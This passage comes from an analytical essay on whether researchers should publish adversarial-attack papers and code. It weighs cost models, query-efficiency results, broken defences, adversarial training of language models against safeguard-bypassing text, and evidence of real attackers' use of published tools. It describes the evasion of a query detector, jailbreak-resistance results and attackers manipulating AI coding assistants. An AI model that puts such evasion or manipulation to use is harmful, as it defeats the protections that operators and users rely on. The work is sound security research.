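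Publishing target-specific information makes attackers more likely to know of a weakness, but it also makes an attack less likely to succeed if it leads to better protection. If protection doesn't improve, publication can't lower the risk. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers have a 60% chance of already knowing about a weakness, and that an attack using it would succeed half the time. The chance of a successful attack is then 30%. If publication raises the chance that attackers know to 100% but leads to repairs that halve the attack's success rate to 25%, the overall chance falls to 25%. If attackers had started with only a 20% chance of knowing, publication would have raised the overall chance from 10% to 25%.

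According to Shapiro and Siegel, the operator wouldn't make the repairs without publication because private firms don't pay the full cost of an attack and so spend too little on preventing one. US power companies, for instance, began seriously stockpiling spare transformers only after many articles had pointed out the danger. Public test results on named image services could put the same pressure on their suppliers. This is probably the best argument for publishing the results, but the pressure doesn't depend on publishing the code.

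Shapiro and Siegel also explain why sharing information with selected people often works less well than hoped. The information has to reach experts who can use it, but outsiders can request it only if they know it exists, and officials can offer it only if they know who the experts are. In counterterrorism, neither condition usually holds. US statistical agencies meet the first by publishing their survey forms, which show researchers which confidential data to request. A team that publishes an attack paper and restricts only the code is in a similar position, because testers who read the paper know what to ask for. Selective sharing should therefore work better for attack code than it did for counterterrorism, though each new recipient adds some risk of a leak.

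Officials and researchers also face different pressures when deciding whether to publish. Shapiro and Siegel surveyed 186 US homeland-security officials and industry staff, and 53% thought a political backlash very likely if they released information about a weakness and someone then attacked it. That fear makes officials too secretive. Machine-learning researchers earn credit for publishing, and a later crime is hard to trace to one paper, so they are probably biased towards release. *Protecting Sensitive Information* therefore argues for self-restraint by authors, since greater discipline doesn't require formal restrictions on speech.

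### What a cheaper attack is worth

A simple cost model shows how speed and free code affect an attacker's decision. The dollar amounts are illustrative. Suppose an attacker tries the same trick on m targets. Each attempt succeeds with probability p and brings in V dollars if it does. It takes n queries, which cost c dollars each, and building the tool costs F dollars once. The attack pays when

$$m(pV - nc) > F$$

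Suppose an average attempt brings in $25 (pV) and uses $10 of queries (nc), and the tool costs $2,000. The attacker nets $15 per target before paying for the tool, and needs 134 targets to make a profit. If a new method cuts queries to a tenth, the query cost per target falls to $1 and 84 targets are enough. If free code then cuts the cost of the tool to $100, mostly for setup, 5 targets are enough. The table shows the other combinations and the same calculation for targets that bring in $5 on average.

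| | Targets needed at $25 each | Targets needed at $5 each |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack, attacker builds the tool | 134 | Never pays |
| Old attack, free code | 7 | Never pays |
| New attack, attacker builds the tool | 84 | 501 |
| New attack, free code | 5 | 26 |

For the more valuable targets, free code matters far more than speed. Free code cuts the number from 134 to 7 with the old method, while the new method alone cuts it only to 84. For the less valuable targets, speed is decisive, because the old attack loses $5 each time even when the code is free.

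Withholding the code of a new attack therefore mainly stops small attackers. Someone with five or ten targets worth $25 each would lose money by spending $2,000 to build the tool. Someone with 10,000 such targets makes $238,000 if they build it and $239,900 if the code is free, a difference too small to deter them. If the paper alone is enough to build the tool, the large attacker gets nearly the full benefit of publication without the code.

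In the model, the success rate and the number of queries are separate, but a limit on queries connects them. Under a tight limit, a faster attack can turn a loss into a profit without using fewer queries. Within 50 queries, the attack of Liu and colleagues succeeded on 55% of images and the best older one on 22.5%. Suppose a success is worth $40 and 50 queries cost $10. The older attack then brings in an average of $9 per target and loses $1, while the new one brings in $22 and makes a profit of $12.

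Several other assumptions are easy to break:

- Every target has the same value, and the value stays constant. Dark Reading's *Disclosure Helps Bad Guys*, a column by a security practitioner, describes how a released tool lets in unskilled attackers, who compete with the earlier ones and reduce what each can earn. Total harm may still rise.
- The defender does nothing. In practice an operator who notices 10,000 attempts will tighten limits or charge more for queries, and the later attempts will do worse than the first.
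- The attacker wants money. A spy or a stalker may have only one target and value it so highly that neither the queries nor the tool matters much.
- Each attacker builds a separate tool. If one criminal builds it and sells copies, the buyers' cost falls without any help from researchers.
- There is no easier way to do the same thing. An attacker who can get past the filter by cropping a picture won't pay for any adversarial attack, however cheap.

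### What holding back is worth

Restriction also has a cost, because defenders lose time. A second illustrative model compares the two effects. Suppose a team restricts its attack for T months. Each month this prevents harm worth h and would, if nobody else had access, cost defenders progress worth d, in the same units. If the team gives some defenders access, they keep a share s of that progress. The value of the restriction is

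$$T\,\big(h - (1-s)\,d\big)$$

For example, a four-month restriction with h = 10 and d = 12 prevents 40 units of harm. If no defenders have access, 48 units of progress are lost, so the restriction's value is −8. If selected defenders keep half the progress, the loss falls to 24 and the value rises to 16. The restriction breaks even when defenders keep one sixth of the progress. If everyone who can help has full access, no progress is lost and the value is 40. Coordinated disclosure for software is roughly based on this idea.

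The length of the delay multiplies the gain or loss from the restriction but doesn't affect whether the restriction is worthwhile. A team that has misjudged h and d therefore does more damage the longer it waits.

Because classifiers have no complete fix, publication may lead to little defensive progress. In that case d is small and restriction loses little. With d at 3 instead of 12, even total secrecy for four months is worth 28. But h may also be small. If attackers would hardly use the method and h is only 2, the same secrecy is worth −4. Anyone who argues for restriction only because defences are poor is ignoring h.

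The model also treats s and h as independent, but Shapiro and Siegel's point about new holders shows why they aren't. Suppose that keeping half the progress means giving access to so many people that leaks lower the harm prevented from 10 to 6 a month. The value then drops from 16 to zero, so access for ten well-chosen testers could easily be better than access for a thousand.

Delaying release may also postpone harm without reducing it, which calculations using steady monthly rates don't show. If criminals would exploit an attack for a year after its release, whatever the release date, four months of secrecy would delay that year but not shorten it. The restriction prevents harm only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a supplier tightening its query limits.

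No one knows the rates either. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security writer Schneier admits that he can give only a "hand-wavy answer" when people ask him whether attackers or defenders are winning on the internet. He welcomes a proposal to track trends with data that companies already report. Estimating the effect of a single paper would be even harder.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

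Withholding a result matters less if another group will soon publish the same thing, but this doesn't turn a good restriction into a bad one. Researchers often go further and say that withholding is then pointless. In the model, earlier publication by a rival shortens T. If the rival publishes after one month instead of four, the value of a helpful restriction falls from 16 to 4, and the value of a harmful one changes from −8 to −2.

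Shevlane and Dafoe go further and say that researchers should not consider whether others would publish the result anyway. A researcher should instead ask which decision she would want "rolled out across the whole field". If ten groups could each publish a dangerous result, and each goes ahead because it expects the other nine to, all ten publish even though all ten might have preferred that nobody did. Each group is right about the others only because they reason the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe do consider whether attackers could discover the result themselves. This distinction is reasonable because a norm among researchers can bind other researchers but not criminals.

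They respond in the same way to the claim that a paper adds only a small step, and recommend judging the line of research it belongs to. This advice suits attack research well. A paper that halves the number of queries an attack needs may look harmless, but five such papers in succession would bring 5,000 queries down to about 156.

The reply works only if the field can adopt a common rule. Without a rule or any prospect of one, a student who withholds her code loses the credit and may protect nobody. She can still try to persuade a conference to adopt a rule, but she can't act as though it already existed. Attack research is also spread over many countries and needs little equipment, so one group that hasn't agreed to the rule could undo much of its benefit.

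Considering what would happen if every researcher followed the same policy doesn't always favour restraint, either. If everyone had withheld strong attacks, engineers would have kept trusting defensive distillation. A rule against publishing strong attacks would leave the field unable to tell good defences from bad ones. A narrower rule would preserve most of that ability. For example, it might require teams to publish the paper but give query-saving code only to testers who ask for it. A conference could also enforce such a rule more easily than a promise by each author to be careful.

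### What the framework leaves out

Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that they consider only security, not the scientific or economic benefits of openness, so a result that slightly reduces security might still be worth publishing. They also concentrate on deliberate misuse.

A bigger weakness is that the factors have no weights. Two careful people could agree that a faster attack is hard to discover, moderately easy to apply and impossible to fix completely, yet disagree about whether to publish it. Swire's model has the same limit because it ranks its variables only as high or low. The factors can help reveal a careless argument, such as one that assumes a patch will follow, but they can't settle a close case.

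The framework also assumes we know who the attackers and defenders are, as did the impact statements that Albert and colleagues criticised. When police use a classifier to track protesters, the police are the "defender" in the framework, so someone has to decide whose security counts before estimating any of the factors.

Motives also complicate the estimates of h and d, because nobody can measure either directly and people can choose the estimates that suit them. Swire later added motives to his theory, and Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes how a company may hide or reveal information to beat its rivals. A supplier of image classifiers has a commercial reason to call an embarrassing attack too dangerous to publish, while a researcher who wants citations has a reason to call it essential for defence.

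## What experiments show about gains to attackers and defenders

Experiments can measure how many queries an attack needs, how many images it succeeds on, how far a stronger attack lowers a model's robust accuracy, and how much computing time a faster attack saves an engineer who trains on attacked inputs. These quantities contribute to the harm or protection that follows from a single paper, but nobody can measure the harm or protection itself.

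### Queries per success

In 2018, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published the Boundary Attack, an early attack for settings where the attacker sees only the model's predicted label. In *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared it with their own method on a standard set of small colour photographs. When no pixel value could change by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, HopSkipJump succeeded on about 70% of images within 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to reach that rate.

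The size of a gain like this twentyfold saving in one year depends on how well the rival attack was programmed. Chen and co-authors also ran both attacks on larger photographs and measured the typical change each needed to fool the classifier. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's change was about one fourteenth the size of the Boundary Attack's. When Tashiro and colleagues made the same comparison on the same type of network, but with the more efficient Foolbox version of the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump's change was nearly a third the size. The test images and settings also differed, so better code may not explain the whole discrepancy.

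Published averages can also mislead, because they usually count only the queries spent on successes. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) compares a new attack, also called RayS, with HopSkipJump on a large-image classifier. Within 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images and HopSkipJump on only 19.9%. HopSkipJump's median success still took fewer queries (183, compared with 296 for RayS), because it succeeded only on the easy images.

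An attacker pays for the failures as well. If a share s of images succeed after q queries on average, and the attacker spends the full limit of B queries on each of the others, then

$$\text{queries per success} = q + B\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

On Chen and Gu's figures that comes to about 41,000 queries for HopSkipJump and 590 for RayS.

Liu and colleagues tested a longer series of attacks against one common classifier, using 200 photographs and a maximum change of about 13 brightness levels. They left out the Boundary Attack but included HopSkipJump, RayS and the strongest earlier method they found, from *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024). The success rates below are theirs, and the last two columns are calculated by applying the formula to their results.

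| Attack | Success within 50 queries | Success within 1,000 queries | Queries per success, limit 50 | Queries per success, limit 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump (2019) | 6% | 20.5% | 800 | 4,000 |
| RayS (2020) | 16.5% | 89.5% | 300 | 430 |
| ADBA (2024) | 22.5% | 93.5% | 200 | 230 |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 55% | 97.5% | 64 | 160 |

With 200 images, the gap between 22.5% and 55% is far too large to be chance, while the gap between 93.5% and 97.5% is only eight images. The newest method's advantage is therefore clearest when the attacker can make few queries. An attacker with thousands of interchangeable pictures can keep the average down to 64 queries per success by abandoning each picture after 50. Someone who needs one particular picture to succeed can't do that, and may need many more queries if that picture is a hard one.

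The HopSkipJump row may be unreliable. In the original tests on the same type of network, the attack fooled the network on more than half the images after 5,000 queries, with changes well below the limit of 13 levels. Liu and colleagues report 21% success after the same number of queries, close to Chen and Gu's 19.9% after 10,000. The later papers may have run the attack with unsuitable settings. RayS is a safer starting point for measuring progress, because its inventors and Liu and colleagues both found that it succeeds on nearly every image given enough queries. From RayS to the 2026 method, the number of queries needed per success fell by a factor of about 4.6 under the tight limit and 2.7 under the loose one.

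Those factors are much smaller than the gain over the Boundary Attack, but they are the relevant ones for deciding whether to release the 2026 code. If Liu and colleagues had withheld everything, attackers would still have had the methods in the other rows, so they would have lost at most the difference between the last row and the one above it.

Other groups are also working on label-only attacks, so a method that one group withholds may not stay unknown for long, although another group might not find the same method. *BlackboxBench* (2023), which runs 29 query-based attacks in a common framework, found that label-only attacks became more successful and more efficient from 2017 to 2022. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, claim better query efficiency than 13 earlier methods and link to public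 code. *GuidedRay* (2026) continues this work for attackers who want one particular wrong label.

Attackers can also save queries without a new search method, by using other classifiers as substitutes for the target. When Tashiro and colleagues added four downloaded classifiers to the old Boundary Attack, it needed fewer than 3,500 queries to match what HopSkipJump and another leading attack achieved with 10,000. Substitute classifiers still helped substantially when they had been trained on photographs of entirely different kinds of object. The best label-only attack in *BlackboxBench* used a substitute model too. A licence on attack code doesn't cover these classifiers, because they are ordinary research models that people publish for other reasons.

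### Where the gain shrinks

All the attacks in the table targeted an undefended classifier. Liu and colleagues also tested attacks on two classifiers hardened by adversarial training, again with 1,000 queries per image.

| Attack | Success on hardened small-image model | Success on hardened large-image model |
|---|---|---|
| RayS (2020) | 20.5% | 44.5% |
| ADBA (2024) | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | 21.0% | 48.5% |

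If these tests also used 200 images, the differences are one or two images in the first column and seven or eight in the second. A variant of the 2026 attack with a fixed setting did slightly better, at 22.5% and 50.5%. Six years of work on reducing queries therefore gained attackers very little against hardened models at this budget. Against the undefended large-image classifier, the 2026 attack succeeded on 97.5% of images with the same number of queries. The hardened model has a different architecture, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference. Still, an operator who fears a faster attack would probably gain more from hardening the model than from the attack's code staying secret.

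The 2026 attack also needed more queries against a larger, newer model trained on images and text together, averaging 1,555 per image to succeed every time, compared with 180 against the common classifier. Half the images took 103 queries or fewer, but a few took thousands, which raised the average.

ADBA, the older attack, was already fairly effective against the four commercial services. Under the same limit on changes as before, it succeeded on 33% of images at Tencent, 53% at Google, 65% at Baidu and 83% at Imagga. The new attack raised these rates to 75%, 100%, 90% and 100%. At Google, Tencent and Baidu, the improvement was mainly in how often the attack worked, because a successful ADBA attack already took only 26 to 28 queries on average, compared with 19 or 20 for the new one.

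The evasion of Blacklight, the detector of suspiciously similar queries, was less novel than the 2026 abstract suggests. Liu and colleagues report in the body of the paper that an earlier attack, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, matched theirs in both success and detection rate. The new attack needed far fewer queries and made smaller changes to the images, but a well-read attacker could already have known that evasion was possible. Evading the detector also didn't guarantee fooling the protected classifier, which the new attack did on only 43% of images within 100 queries.

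Real services may present difficulties that a laboratory classifier lacks, such as randomness in their answers. *PopSkipJump* (2021) reports that slight randomness was enough to break the traditional label-only attacks, even when they repeated each query and took a majority vote. The same paper introduces an attack that copes with the randomness using only a few more queries, so an operator who had relied on noise as a defence would have lost most of that protection once attackers adopted the new method.

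### What stronger attacks told defenders

Besides attacking undefended models with RayS, Chen and Gu ran it on five published defences for small colour photographs and compared the results with those of a standard gradient attack with full access to the model. The figures are robust accuracy, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Defence | Robust accuracy, gradient attack | Robust accuracy, RayS |
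|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 54.0% |
| TRADES, a variant of it | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 46.9% |

Under the gradient attack, the three newer defences looked better than the two older ones, and adversarial interpolation looked best by a wide margin. Under RayS, which uses only the model's predicted labels, all three ranked below the older two. An engineer who had chosen a defence by its published figure would have picked a weaker one. A gradient attack can fail because the gradient points it in an unhelpful direction, and a label-only attack avoids this problem because it doesn't use the gradient.

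The attack's efficiency made this test possible. HopSkipJump had lowered the accuracy of adversarial interpolation to 70.5%, slightly below the gradient attack's figure, which hinted at the problem, but it was too slow to show the full extent. Attacks that need fewer queries can therefore help even a model's owner, who could compute gradients directly.

That benefit has limits. Chen and Gu allowed 40,000 queries per image, which is practical for testers who run the model on their own machines. These testers have little use for an attack that works within 50 queries, since RayS, ADBA and the 2026 method all succeed on every image of an undefended classifier within 5,000. The latest reductions in queries mostly help people who pay for each query or fear detection, a group that includes outside auditors and everyone who attacks a commercial service. The case for restricting code is therefore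 stronger for a method that only saves the last few hundred queries than for one that finds weaknesses other attacks miss.

White-box attacks also need less computation now, which helps defenders more directly. A well-tuned older attack needed 180,000 gradient computations per image to reduce one hardened classifier's robust accuracy to 44.51%. The method of Tashiro and colleagues, before any tuning, reduced it to 44.45% with 400 per image. A laboratory without the computing power for the first test can easily run the second, and neither test changes the classifier's true robustness.

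Defenders have also tried to standardise such tests. AutoAttack, released in 2020, combines several attacks into one fixed procedure, and RobustBench is a public benchmark that ranks defences by their robust accuracy. These tools make it harder for inventors to overstate a defence's robustness by testing it against a weak attack. Attack researchers use them too. For example, Liu and colleagues cite RobustBench as a source of the hardened models on which they tested their method.

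### Thirteen broken defences

A fixed set of attacks can still miss weaknesses specific to one defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences recently accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. They brought every defence's accuracy under attack substantially below the published claim. Most of the defended models did no better under attack than comparable models without the defence.

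Almost all the inventors of these defences had tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the particular defence. Such attacks appeared in almost no defence papers in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But many inventors had reused an adaptive attack built against a different defence, without changing it to suit their own.

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they selected, but they chose them to illustrate different ideas, not at random, so the result doesn't prove that every defence of the period was broken. They also say that some of the underlying techniques might work in another form. Still, the result is hard to dismiss because they reported every defence they had initially selected.

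The researchers' diagnosis complicates the usual case for publishing new attacks. They needed no new technical tools, since well-known methods were enough once someone had studied the defence and aimed them properly. The field had lacked careful use of the attacks it already had. They concluded that this work can't be automated, and they described how they reached each attack, including their first guesses, so that others could learn to do the same. On this evidence, defenders may gain more from a good account of how to test than from an even faster attack, although attackers can learn from that account too.

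Access to the defences' code also mattered. All thirteen teams had published their code or supplied it on request, and Tramèr and colleagues studied it to find the weak points. If the teams had kept it secret, the false claims might have lasted longer.

Before submitting their paper, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the team behind each defence and offered code or altered images to check the results. All but one team acknowledged that the attacks worked, and that team didn't reply to the first message. Tramèr and colleagues then released the code for all their attacks so that others could reproduce the results, and to encourage further testing.

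Notifying the inventor of a broken defence resembles coordinated disclosure, but its purpose is to keep the record accurate. The inventor usually has no patch to write and can only confirm or dispute the finding. The notice is still valuable, but it doesn't help a company that has quietly adopted the defence and doesn't know that anyone has broken it. This matters little when the defence is a research prototype with few or no users.

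### Cheaper training

Testing only shows an engineer how weak a model is. Adversarial training can make the model stronger, and a faster attack directly reduces the computing time that training needs.

The clearest recent measurement comes from language models, whose safeguards attackers try to bypass with specially written text. An earlier training method, R2D2, searched for such text during training, which took 2,570 passes through the model for each example. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced that search with an attack that took 20 passes. The attack makes small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words in the model, much as an image attack changes pixel values.

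One training update took 3.2 seconds with the new method and 1,567.8 seconds (about 26 minutes) with the old one. This somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because it used 64 examples per update and the old one used 256. Per example, the saving is about 120-fold. Over a whole training run, which was also shorter with the new method, Xhonneux and colleagues put the saving at a factor of at least 299.

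The more efficient training also worked better. One kind of test attack succeeded 40% of the time against the model trained the old way and 10% of the time against a comparable model trained the new way. No attack in the main tests succeeded against one small model, but those tests used only 40 prompts, and a model that fails 7% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 40. When the team repeated the training without the attack, robustness didn't improve, so the gain came from the attack.

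The older model had a serious fault that measuring robust accuracy alone would have missed. It had learned to refuse requests phrased as commands, including "Tell me a story", but would answer a dangerous question if someone asked politely. The new models refused far fewer harmless requests, though they too lost some general ability. The largest had 7 billion parameters, and Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try the method on models ten times that size.

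This kind of speed favours defenders more than a query-saving attack does, because it depends on altering the model's internal values. The engineers who train the model can do that, but customers who can only send text to a hosted service can't. The advantage lasts only while the weights stay private, since anyone who has downloaded a model can use the technique against it.

A fast attack is also of little use if it is too weak. Tramèr and colleagues found several defences whose inventors claimed that combining them with adversarial training added robustness. Many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had missed the model's real weaknesses.

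### From a changed label to harm

In most of these experiments, an attack succeeds when a correctly labelled image gets any other label, so mistaking a husky for a malamute counts as much as mistaking a weapon for a toy. Many real attackers need a particular wrong label, which is harder to get. In tests by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, HopSkipJump needed about 1,000 queries to make good altered versions of large photographs when any wrong label would do, but 10,000 to 20,000 when the label was chosen in advance. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter is in between, since several wrong labels would work, but not all.

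Even getting a classifier to output the wrong label the attacker wants is only one step in a crime, since a human moderator or a second filter may still catch the result. None of these experiments measures how much a success is worth to the attacker, a value that the cost model in the theory section assumes.

Researchers set the limits in benchmarks to suit their own needs, not to match attackers' circumstances. A maximum change of 13 brightness levels keeps comparisons fair and the image recognisable, but a spammer can accept visible damage as long as the message is readable, and so may succeed with less effort than the tables suggest. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright stopped at 25,000 queries per image because their computing resources were limited, whereas a real attacker has to worry about the service's charges and about losing the account. The first difference helps attackers and the second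 hinders them, so the laboratory figures are neither an upper nor a lower bound on what attackers can achieve in practice.

The experiments also compare one attack with another, or a defence's old score with its new one. None measures the effect of publishing an attack. The difference between two rows of a results table is the gain to someone who adopts the new method at once and uses it well. In practice, attackers gain nothing if no criminal reads the paper, and defenders gain nothing if no engineer changes a model because of it.

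A conference could in principle come closer to an answer by running a randomised trial. It could ask researchers with accepted attack papers to release their code either immediately or after a year, chosen at random, then track who uses each program and how soon defences against it appear. Readers could still write the delayed code themselves from the paper, so the trial would measure the effect of releasing code, not of publishing the idea. It would also need many papers, because serious misuse traceable to a particular program is likely to be rare.

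## What real attackers take from published research

Without a trial like that, the best evidence comes from investigations of real attacks. Investigators have found little about attacks on machine-learning systems, but ordinary hacking is much better documented and offers a useful comparison.

### Blurred logos and missing names

Attackers usually beat machine-learning systems with simple tricks, according to Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The team combined academics with engineers from Meta and two security companies. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

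They then asked a cybersecurity company for the logs of its phishing detector. The detector uses several image classifiers to spot fake web pages, for example by recognising a bank's logo on a page that the bank doesn't own. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial attacks, then worked out what in each page had made the result uncertain.

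| What the phishing page did | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Piled up or tiled forms and images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Disguised the login wording, e.g. "Passwrd" | 6 |
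| Masked part of the page | 3 |

Some pages used more than one trick. None of them requires mathematics, and phishers have used several of them for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

However, the sample contains only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. If an attack had worked well enough for the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, nobody would have sent that page to an analyst. The study therefore shows only partly successful evasion. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't prove how attackers made a given page, since a logo blurred by guesswork may look the same as one blurred by an optimisation program.

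Their description of Facebook's defences helps explain why a spammer might not bother with optimisation. A forbidden picture has to pass four layers. The first checks for signs that a program is doing the posting, the second for a fake or stolen account, and the third for behaviour unlike an ordinary user's. Only the fourth contains the image classifiers that researchers often attack. A spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked the picture. An attack that needs fewer queries would help with the first layer, but it wouldn't keep the second from detecting a fake account.

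Labour also costs more than researchers tend to assume. In a discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than the optimisation. That is the fixed cost F in the cost model from the theory section, which is reduced by free code but not by a faster algorithm.

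A 2021 contest showed that the number of queries an attack makes can be a poor guide to the labour it takes. Entrants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded every time, and the organisers ranked them by the number of queries they made.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
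| 2nd | 343 | |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

A criminal who could easily send many queries would have preferred the fourth-placed method. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners took eight times as long as the third-placed contestant, but this overstates their effort, because they waited to see how their rivals did.

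Researchers also mostly work on problems that criminals don't have. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. About half the papers came with public code, so plenty was available to any criminal who wanted it.

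### Has this changed?

Attackers have much better software now than in 2022, mainly because they can use language models. Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (February 2026) stated that the company had seen no direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products by advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, patient hackers who often work for states). These groups instead used AI as an assistant. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it helped them research targets, deceive victims and develop malware faster.

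Google did see frequent model extraction, or copying a model by querying it, by private-sector organisations around the world. Researchers had studied this attack on machine-learning systems for years, so there is at least one exception to the rule that real attackers keep things simple. This makes sense because a company that wants to copy a model already employs people who can train one, and the reward is large. Google didn't say in its announcement whether any of these organisations used published research code.

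Later reports describe attackers avoiding direct attacks on the model. CircleID's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are Growing, Google Warns* reports that Google considers frontier models hard to compromise directly but finds weaknesses in the plugins, connectors and other tools attached to them. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-linked espionage group that combined language models with Phalanx, an open-source offensive security tool.

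By November the list of such programs had grown. NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* (2026) reports that Google had seen attackers misuse ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, all open-source frameworks for security testing. Intruders used CAIRN against American aerospace targets, and someone spent several weeks scanning organisations in Asia with a platform based on PentAGI. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale, though their methods weren't necessarily new.

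None of these accounts describes an attacker who fooled a classifier with a published adversarial attack. The closest is Khaama Press's remark that some groups manipulated AI coding assistants into introducing malicious software. That would count as an adversarial attack, but the article doesn't explain the method or connect it with any research.

Google hasn't reported such attacks, but this is weak evidence that they don't happen, because the company learns about attacks mainly from its own products and from the break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. It probably wouldn't learn about a spammer who got a picture past another company's filter.

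ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE, covers more kinds of attack. It contained 42 case studies in November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. These include exercises, so the total is not a count of crimes. In PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of one ATLAS record, a red team (people who attack a system to test it) used full knowledge of a model to optimise their inputs and then fooled the live system. In another case, PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own red team got a commercial face-identification service to make a mistake the team had chosen.

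Liaghati (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2025) presented examples of recent malicious attacks at a NIST event, including some on the systems that host AI rather than on the model itself. This fits what Google describes.

Criminals do have suitable targets. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that Gmail's malware classifier depended partly on a single neural network, which researchers could fool with inputs built on a substitute model. There was no sign that any criminal had done the same, but such an attack would probably appear in Gmail's records as an ordinary attachment.

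### Which hacking tools attackers copy

Specialists in ordinary computer security have long argued about whether to publish offensive tools. Critics say that free tools save criminals the work of writing their own, while supporters say that they educate defenders and let companies test themselves. In *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak (2020) wrote that there was very little evidence for either view. He used the large malware collection at Intezer, the security company where he worked, to find out which tools attackers had copied.

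The same source code can compile into quite different machine code depending on the compiler's settings. For *The OST map*, Litvak therefore compiled each tool under many settings, recorded the resulting patterns, and searched for them in millions of malware samples. A match means that the malware contains the tool's code, even if the criminal has changed the names and messages inside it. For tools that exist only as scripts, he relied on security companies' published reports.

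ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) reports 129 tools. The Daily Swig (2020) reports 80 projects checked for copied code and 29 scripts, which add up to 109. The two accounts agree on the main results.

Every kind of attacker used the tools, from ordinary malware gangs to state hackers. The most popular were libraries for memory injection, a way of running a program without saving it as a file that a virus scanner would detect, and remote access tools, which let an intruder control someone else's computer. Tools for stealing passwords were much less popular. Litvak thought this was because criminals could get better ones on underground forums. This looks like a case of counterfactual possession, in which publishing another password stealer would have given those criminals little.

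Litvak also found that attackers rarely used tools whose complex features took a deeper understanding to operate, even when the tools were obviously powerful. This is the most relevant finding for adversarial attacks, but ZDNet reports it without figures. The method also detects copying, so it misses a skilled group that studied a difficult tool and wrote its own version, and may understate how much difficult tools influenced attackers.

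The attackers fell into three groups. The least skilled pasted in code they barely understood and often forgot to remove text that gave them away. A middle group, mostly criminals, could adapt the tools. The most skilled, often working for states, built the tools into their own software or used them for disguise. For example, a group called Turla began its break-ins with Metasploit, a testing tool. Because so many other people had Metasploit, a failed break-in left only traces that could have come from anyone. This disguise was useful even though Turla hardly needed to save money on tools.

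Litvak doubted whether releasing complete remote access tools did much good, but he didn't claim to have settled the question. He told The Daily Swig that the evidence on offensive security tools (OSTs) was still incomplete and lacked, in particular, "hard data for the benefits of OST projects". His map records only misuse, so it leaves out companies that used one of these tools to find and fix a weakness.

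Copied code does help defenders in one way, by making malware easier to recognise. Intezer searched for users of one memory-injection library and found tools of the Lazarus hacking group that almost no virus scanner had detected. But this worked only because the attackers had adopted the library, so the benefit offsets some of the harm of publication and can't be the reason to publish.

Litvak advised authors who want to publish anyway to make their tools harder to use, or to build in unusual values that defenders can detect. For example, Mimikatz, a tool for moving from one computer to others on the same network, creates login tickets that last ten years by default, which no normal system does. Researchers who publish adversarial attacks could similarly give their queries a recognisable default pattern. Defenders could then detect people who run the code unchanged, though a competent programmer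 would remove the pattern.

### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

Litvak counted what attackers had adopted but did not measure whether they attacked more as a result. Researchers have studied that question for exploit code, which demonstrates how to use a particular software flaw. They have good data because security organisations list each known flaw publicly, and companies can record attacks against it.

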